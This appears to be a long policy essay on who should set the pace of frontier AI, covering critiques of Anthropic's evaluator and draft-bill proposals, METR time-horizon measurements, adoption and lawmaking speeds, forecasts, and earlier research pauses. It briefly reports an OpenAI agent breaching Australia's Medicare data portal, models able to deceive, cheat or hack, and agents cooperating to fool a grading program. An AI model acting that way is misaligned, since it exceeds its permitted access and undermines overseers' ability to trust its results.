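Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere about the danger but shouldn't set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of his concern, because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf says that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

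Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns embedded evaluators, whom Amodei likened to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that enforcement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

Money makes the problem worse. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may hesitate to annoy a future employer. If Anthropic matches the salary, the evaluator is paid by the company they are inspecting. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion."

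METR's work at OpenAI partly supports Gyges, since worry about future invitations affected some of the drafting. But the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still be useful.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A month after Karpf's article, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

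Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described safety advocates as "viscerally angry" about the bill. They objected that evaluators would need no license, that the government would have to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent, and that the bill would override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that Anthropic's bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Hashim also feared that a weak law would prevent a stronger one.

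The word "imminent" is a serious weakness. The attack on Hugging Face did too little damage to meet the test, and a court might not accept Amodei's forecast of a far more destructive swarm as proof that the risk is imminent.

The draft also seems narrower than Amodei's own proposal in June. Politico's list of grounds for blocking a model omits automated AI research, which Amodei's proposal covered. Anthropic also told Congress in June not to override state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

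Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it. He said it left out some things the company would like, such as Amodei's ideas on pacing, which were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that circulating a bill shows Congress what a company would settle for, so an opening offer this weak was a bad sign.

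Cimino's explanation reasonably accounts for the missing speed limit, since Amodei had published the September essay only weeks earlier. But it doesn't explain why the draft made models so hard to block.

Amodei's November outline went much further and would let the government block even internal training. An admirer could say that Anthropic listened to criticism, while Karpf could call the change proof that the company's positions shift with the circumstances. Anthropic's lobbying requests to Congress will now be better evidence of which view is right than either essay.

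### Who could set the pace instead

People who distrust the companies still need somebody who understands the technology, but the companies have the unreleased models and most of the relevant knowledge.

Karpf favors tougher enforcement by existing agencies and repeats Lina Khan's point that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to head, could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. An advantage of this approach is that officials don't need to know the right speed for AI. They make companies pay for the damage, and companies slow down when they expect to owe too much. But Anthropic's warning about insurance suggests that the worst damage could exceed what anyone can pay.

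Congress could fix several of Karpf's complaints about evaluators. It could require companies to give them access, as Amodei now proposes, and have a public agency choose them and pay them from a levy on the industry. At $400,000 each, twenty evaluators at each of five companies would cost $40 million a year. That is affordable, but $400,000 wouldn't attract the engineers who, Karpf notes, receive offers worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

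States are trying weaker versions. A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, though the developers would still choose who inspects them. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal has divided the companies. California requires a registry of AI auditors, but the deadline is not until January 2029, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

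Legal force is no guarantee either. Government examiners already worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

Even excellent evaluators would answer only part of the objection. They could report that a company had waited 30 days when the law required 60, but somebody else would have to decide whether 60 was the right number. Sanders and Casar would give such decisions to a cabinet department, whose head would answer to the president. Under Trump, who has dismissed the safety warnings, that department might set no limit. Some reformers would rather consult randomly chosen citizens, who have no stake in the companies. But those citizens would need experts to explain the technology, and many of those experts work for the companies or used to.

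## How fast AI moves and how fast institutions respond

Amodei, Sanders and most of their critics argue about the gap between how fast AI moves and how fast institutions respond, but nobody has measured it directly. Researchers can measure how quickly models improve on tests, how quickly people and firms adopt them, and how long a legislature takes to pass a law. These measures use different units, and the gap can look a thousandfold or barely fivefold, depending on which ones people compare.

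### Measuring AI in human working time

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone.

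METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 25 percent of 36-hour tasks.

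The 50 percent success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the doubling time fell from a historical average of about 210 days to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time as four months.

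The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at its release in early 2026, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

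In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The check could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people. In that case, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and AI would have progressed faster than the chart suggests.

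Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in the length of tasks AI could complete was less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't account for the recent growth, which is in a range where longer tasks are harder.

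Mathematics shows a similar acceleration. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in November 2024, the best models solved under 2 percent. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), they reached 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. FrontierMath can now measure little further progress, because even a much better model could gain at most six points.

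### Test tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores their work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work. For one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful, Newsroom America reported.

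OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how well AI does real research work inside their companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the models' time horizons on this work, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, with the horizons their benchmark scores would suggest. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, Naam extrapolates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's real-work horizon of about 12 minutes.

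This comparison is rough. Naam estimated the horizons from scores on a general index of AI capability because METR hadn't measured these models' horizons. Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete, which would lower a human's success rate too. Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies, has not released comparable data. Still, these problems can't easily explain a 33-fold difference.

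The 33-fold gap between AI's time horizons on benchmarks and in real work affects estimates of its current level more than estimates of its speed. That gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would be only 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam argues that the two are not growing at the same rate, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, benchmarks will become an increasingly poor guide to what institutions face, though the evidence covers only four months at one company.

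The best evidence that AI development itself has accelerated comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which found progress running at about twice its earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative to avoid helping other developers. Even with full access, the evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

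### How quickly people and firms adopt AI

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that 54.6 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. By comparison, about 20 percent of people used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC, and about 30 percent used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

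But most people used AI for only a small part of their work. Todd estimates that people did 5.7 percent of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, and notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 3.7 percent of firms said in September 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and 9.7 percent did in August 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses a broader definition and counts only firms with at least ten employees. Its figure rose from 8 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025. The levels aren't comparable, but the shares grew at similar rates, doubling about every 16 or 17 months in the US and about every 18 in the EU. METR's horizon now doubles roughly four times as fast.

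These surveys don't measure how heavily each firm uses AI, and they predate most of the progress of 2026. Revenue suggests that paid use has grown quickly since then. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd's figures. But revenue is a poor measure of how widely AI is used, since a few software companies running thousands of agents can spend as much as millions of occasional users.

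In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag shrank over time, from more than a century for steamships and motor ships to less than 20 years for personal computers.

Comin and Hobijn's 45-year figure is the time a technology takes to arrive in a country at all, though people sometimes cite it as the time AI would take to transform the economy. Chatbots reached most countries within months of their release, because people already had phones and internet connections. In later, more relevant work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that newer technologies reach poor countries sooner than older ones did, but that the difference in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has grown.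 AI could follow the same pattern, arriving everywhere quickly but changing some places much more than others.

### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force 40 months later, in August 2024, with most of its rules set to start after that. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began that August. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. It also proposed moving the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

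One advantage of the EU's slowness in passing the AI Act was that legislators had time to add specific rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, 19 months into the process. The Commission's original text had none. If the EU had passed the Act in a year, it would have had to amend it almost immediately.

The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Sam Altman asked senators to license the most powerful models in May 2023, more than three and a half years ago. Congress has acted on a narrower problem with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A senator introduced it in June 2024, and President Trump signed it 11 months later. Websites then had a year to set up a system for removing such images.

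Whether 11 months is fast depends on when you start counting. People began posting AI-made pornographic videos of celebrities in late 2017, so the law came roughly seven and a half years after the problem began. Ogburn had the same difficulty choosing a starting point for industrial accidents.

Other governments have moved faster. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced. New York and Illinois also passed transparency laws, with support from Anthropic, as Amodei notes. A government that controls its legislature, or a state with one dominant party, can evidently act within a year. That speed is not evidence that the rules are good, and China's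 rules also require AI output to respect the state's "core socialist values."

### The doubling arithmetic

Dividing a law's duration in months by the doubling time of AI's time horizon gives the number of doublings, and raising 2 to that number gives the total growth. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles 5.7 times in 40 months and becomes about 52 times as long. If it doubles every four months, it doubles ten times and becomes 1,024 times as long.

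| Law, from first formal proposal to force | Months | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for generative AI | 4 | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| Take It Down Act (United States) | 11 | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| SB 53 (California) | 12 | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| EU AI Act | 40 | 52-fold | 1,024-fold |
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules, if postponed to December 2027 | 80 | about 2,800-fold | about 1,000,000-fold |

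The table applies each growth rate to every law to show how much the result depends on the rate. The four-month doubling time did not hold throughout any of the longer periods. Even a small error in it compounds: over 40 months of lawmaking, the horizon grows about 550-fold if the true doubling time is 10 percent longer than four months, and about 2,200-fold if it is 10 percent shorter.

The same arithmetic helps show whether the gap is widening. If lawmakers always take 40 months and AI's time horizon always doubles every seven months, then by the time each law is finished, models' horizons are 52 times as long as when work on it began. That ratio stays the same from one law to the next, although the difference in hours keeps growing. The ratio rises only if lawmakers slow down or AI speeds up. AI has sped up on METR's tests, so the gap has widened there even if no legislature has become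 slower.

A model's effect on society, however, depends on how many people use it, what they use it for, and how often it fails. A model that can do a month-long programming task therefore doesn't have a thousand times the effect of one that can do a ten-minute task, and it doesn't make a law a thousand times more outdated. If firms' use of AI doubles every 16 or 17 months, the number of firms a law has to cover grows about fivefold during 40 months of lawmaking, which is a serious but familiar problem for regulators.

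Laws also don't have to change with each new AI capability. Legislatures didn't have to rewrite workers' compensation laws for every new machine, because the laws covered injured workers, not equipment. The EU's ban on social scoring will still apply to a model ten times as capable. Rules that depend on technical details become outdated more easily. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and better algorithms will make that number less meaningful. The legislators anticipated this and let the Commission change the threshold without a new law.

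The fivefold figure can be too reassuring. It is a useful guide to discrimination in hiring, where harm grows with use, but not to cyberattacks, where a single attacker may be enough to cause serious harm.

### Three cases from 2026

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

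This is a failure of adaptation, but faster lawmaking in general would not have fixed it, because a government can't respond to an intrusion it doesn't know about. If OpenAI noticed the breach late, the remedy is better monitoring of its agents. If it noticed promptly and waited to tell Australia, a legal deadline for reporting would help, and legislators could write one without understanding how the agent worked.

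Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, which let defenders repair their software first, went better. No legislature had to act, because the developer could decide not to release its product. But Anthropic could also decide to end the restriction, and on June 9, about two months later, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months is enough to fix urgent flaws in widely used software, but probably not enough for a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff.

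The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, saw that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, they limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, from the program committee, describes the rules as experimental.

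The organizers adapted within one annual cycle because a small committee could set the rules and can change them again next year, much as Collingridge advised. But the conference received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in previous years. The videos may help reviewers spot authors who don't understand their own papers, but they don't remove the extra reviewing work. Researchers also adopted AI quickly enough to strain their own institution far sooner than the surveys of firms would suggest.

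### How well forecasters did

Institutions could make up for slow procedures by starting early if they knew what was coming, but recent forecasts would mostly have led them to start too late.

Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

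Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd, more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted that models would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 94 percent in September 2026, more than three years ahead of that forecast.

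Forecasters did much better on adoption than on capabilities. Most expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, not far below the actual 5.7 percent. Most also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by now. Capabilities arrived years earlier than forecast, but the economy as a whole barely changed. This is some of the best evidence for the view that the speed of adoption determines how quickly AI affects the economy.

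Forecasters who underestimated AI progress will not necessarily do so again. Todd attributes many of the misses to doubts about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected for this, and the later predictions were more accurate, but Cotra's record suggests that the problem may not be solved. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, allowing for faster growth than the long-run trend. By early March, that forecast already seemed much too low.

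### Where forecasts stand now

Among prominent forecasting groups, the AI Futures Project expects the fastest AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the contributors predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

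Their main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent. They concluded that the model was wrong and changed their forecast. That was reasonable, but the new forecast depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range and mostly redacted evidence. Simpler extrapolations in the same article, some of which don't use METR's figure, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

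In a debate, AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both agreed that even a chance of about 20 percent requires a serious plan.

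A law begun today that took as long as the EU AI Act would take effect in April 2030, more than a year after the period under debate. By Erdil's estimate, it would have a one-in-five chance of being too late. A law that moved as fast as California's would take effect at the end of 2027, in time for most of the scenarios Erdil considers likely, but possibly after the date the AI Futures Project expects.

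## Whether extra time would be used

Amodei's case for slowing down depends on the extra time being used well. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had few dangerous behaviors to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight."

He mainly wants the time for safety research, but he also mentions public deliberation, and Congress would need time to consider his legislative plans. Each use needs separate evidence that it would help. Time for safety research helps if the research makes models less dangerous, even if Congress does nothing. Time for lawmaking helps only if legislators pass better laws, or pass them before a dangerous capability arrives. Public deliberation achieves little unless it can change what companies and governments do.

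### Safety research

Amodei somewhat understates what researchers could learn in 2023. That October, Anthropic's own staff published a method for picking out individual concepts inside a tiny language model, and seven months later they applied it to one of the company's commercial models. His argument is stronger for research on how models behave, because nobody could have studied how hundreds of agents cooperate to fool a grading program before such agents existed.

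But someone could repeat this argument forever. In 2028 a company might say that the models of 2026 had been too weak for anyone to learn much from them. To know whether extra time is useful now, people would need to know how much safer each extra month makes AI. The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured this.

Gan's model shows how much depends on the missing number. It uses guesses from the AI Futures Project, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if a leading developer goes at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At that speed, the transition takes 18 months. In the model, a regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed about 5 percent a month, and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, since a rival could catch up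 by then.

Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in all. The developer has 30 months, but it must also build the AI in that time. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take over 34 months, and the developer can't keep both promises under any policy. The extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes for could therefore be plenty or far too short, depending on how productive safety research is.

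Slowing down could even do harm if safety research achieved nothing. Gan assumes that a dangerous model adds some risk every month it is in use. In one version, limits on research lengthen development by a year and raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

Developers would also have to change how they work. In Larsen and Dean's example company, only 4 percent of computing power goes to research that doesn't make models more capable. Their proposal would raise this to 11 percent. By Gan's formula, that would speed up safety research by only about 30 percent, because some learning needs no dedicated computing power and adding more gives diminishing returns for the rest.

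Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that human safety researchers are too few and too slow, so AI systems should do much of the work. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a slowdown to be the most valuable. Some advocates of a ban would instead use the time to make human researchers more intelligent, which Carlsmith thinks would take more than a decade. These plans need different rules, because AI systems can't do safety research if the law requires them to be switched off.

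Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, mainly to secure it against theft and improve its alignment, is a small current test of whether extra time would be used. Lotz reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Outsiders could judge the result if the company published what its staff changed in those weeks and how the model's behavior differed afterwards.

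### After the 2023 letter

Under the proposal in the March 2023 open letter, AI labs and outside experts would have spent a six-month pause writing shared safety protocols while developers worked with governments on regulation. The labs didn't pause, but the best publicly announced models barely improved for about nine months. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5, and no competitor announced a convincing rival to GPT-4 until Google presented Gemini Ultra in December. Research and chip purchases continued, so this wasn't the pause the signatories wanted, but it gives some idea of how institutions use that much time.

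Governments did a good deal in the second half of 2023. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Governments including those of the United States and China met at Bletchley Park in November. Kleinman (2026) recalls in *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* that the meeting focused on "the most serious threats imaginable." Britain founded an AI safety institute, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December.

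Much of this didn't last or wasn't binding. The company commitments carried no penalties, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Congress held hearings and private forums with technology executives but passed no law on frontier AI. Governments had acted without a pause because people were alarmed. The results were weak because of politics and the tools governments chose, and another six months would probably not have changed either.

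Part of the public debate was also wasted. Some researchers who work on present harms from AI objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks, and the dispute came to be seen as a conflict between "AI ethics" and "AI safety." Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that the two communities had more in common than this suggested, and that the perceived conflict still makes it harder for people to trust each other and collaborate.

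### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

People who want an AI pause often cite the pause in research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a committee appointed by the US National Academy of Sciences and led by the biologist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumor viruses into them. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the moratorium was voluntary and would last until an international conference had assessed the risks.

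About 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They let most of the work resume, with containment to match the estimated risk of each experiment. They also wanted bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss spent much of the following year engineering such a strain. In June 1976, 16 months after the conference, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded.

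For technical safety, this was a nearly ideal use of time. Scientists stopped work for seven months, agreed on rules and built a new safeguard.

The public had little part in it. One participant recalled in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) being one of four non-scientists at Asilomar. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had told the conference in an open letter that such decisions required public participation. Curtiss himself later warned the NIH that researchers might seem to have a vested interest in the rules, and suggested consulting civic groups. The NIH heard the objections and then published guidelines much like those its experts had recommended, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Many people also worried that the technique would lead to the redesign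 of human beings, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts, and rules on laboratory containment couldn't address that worry.

Public deliberation eventually happened in city politics. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, responded in 1976 to Harvard's plan for a new laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked whether anyone should do this work in one of the country's most densely populated cities. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under stricter rules than the NIH's.

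Critics had expected such rules to drive research away. Scheffler argues that they helped attract the biotechnology industry, because companies knew what they could build and investors had less reason to fear a public revolt. About 90 communities around Boston had passed their own rules by 2024. Cambridge is good evidence that ordinary citizens can use a few months to reach a sensible decision on a technical subject. But the board was answering a narrow question about local health, and it set aside the "philosophical issues" as outside its task. The pace of AI is a much broader question, and many of AI's risks cross borders.

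### Dangerous virus experiments, 2014 to 2017

The pause on gain-of-function research had more official force. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted 10 of them.

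Officials used the time to commission a assessment of the risks and benefits, which ran to about 1,000 pages, and an advisory board held public meetings before making its recommendations in May 2016. The government then took another 19 months to finish a review procedure. Funding resumed in December 2017, after a 38-month pause.

The long wait produced modest results. The new panel met in private and had reviewed only a few projects by 2021. The pause had never applied to companies that didn't take federal money. In May 2025 Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous research of this kind, so the first pause had hardly settled the matter.

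Influenza researchers had already voluntarily paused similar work on bird flu in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days but didn't resume until a year later.

### Edited babies, 2018

Scientists relied on a norm to govern germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children can inherit. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a child until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social consensus. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions.

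The summit had no power to enforce its declaration. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed. Chinese guidelines already prohibited the procedure but carried no criminal penalties. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and China later added a specific offense to its criminal code.

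Nearly every scientist obeyed the norm, a decent record for an unenforced rule. But supporters of a ban on superintelligence think one violation could cause a catastrophe.

### Deadlines and laws

Some skeptics of pacing think that legislators act because of deadlines and crises, and that more time only lets them postpone a decision. The EU's experience partly supports this, since it proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules more than four years after first proposing them. In the United States, Congress renewed an important foreign surveillance power in April 2024, with the Senate voting shortly after it had formally expired. Slower AI progress could also make the public less worried, which would reduce the pressure on Congress.

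Larsen and Dean want governments to spend the year that their proposal might gain on setting up a more durable system. A deadline could push governments to use the time, but deadlines often fail too. In 2011 a 12-member congressional committee failed to agree on at least $1.2 trillion in deficit reduction by its November deadline, even though Congress had threatened both parties with automatic spending cuts that they disliked.

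Whether Congress would use the extra time depends largely on what happens if the deadline passes without a law. If an AI slowdown ends automatically, opponents of regulation only have to wait. If it continues until Congress passes a law, AI companies will want one, but people who prefer an indefinite halt will have little reason to compromise.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Even if people use the time well, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends, because companies would have kept installing chips. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples during a one-year pause.

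This growth also shortens the delay from a partial slowdown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper, considers a developer that halves the computing power it would otherwise use to make AI more capable. If its total computing power stayed constant, it would finish 7.5 months late. Because the total keeps growing, the delay is only 4.1 months.

A leap might be less dangerous than it sounds. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing. The developer waits with a fairly harmless model and then spends less time with each of the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer waits with a more dangerous model. But the calculation assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the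 monthly danger from building stronger models. People who fear a leap think the danger would rise faster, and Gan acknowledges that this could reverse the result.

Accumulated chips also make it easier to cheat on an international agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that at the start of a pause, a rival six months behind would need a year to catch up in secret. After two years of chip growth, it would need less than six months. The other side would have less time to respond, so both would have to pay for closer monitoring. In this example, an agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

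Regulators could prevent a leap by capping the share of computing power used for capabilities research and keeping the cap in force after the pause. If a developer had planned to use half its computing power for this research and had four times as much power after a one-year pause, it could follow its original path by using an eighth of the new total.

Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. Data center construction may slow anyway. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite an estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Either change would make the leap smaller, though better algorithms could still produce one. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms keep improving at a recently estimated pace, a group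 with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach a frozen frontier in a little over two years.

### What AI shares with earlier pauses

| Pause | Who had to comply | Who could enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small scientific field | Nobody, until the NIH attached rules to grants | A conference |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Teams on 21 funded projects | The US government, as their funder | A new review policy, with no fixed date |
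| Germline editing, from 2015 | Any capable laboratory | National governments, unevenly | Safety and broad consensus |

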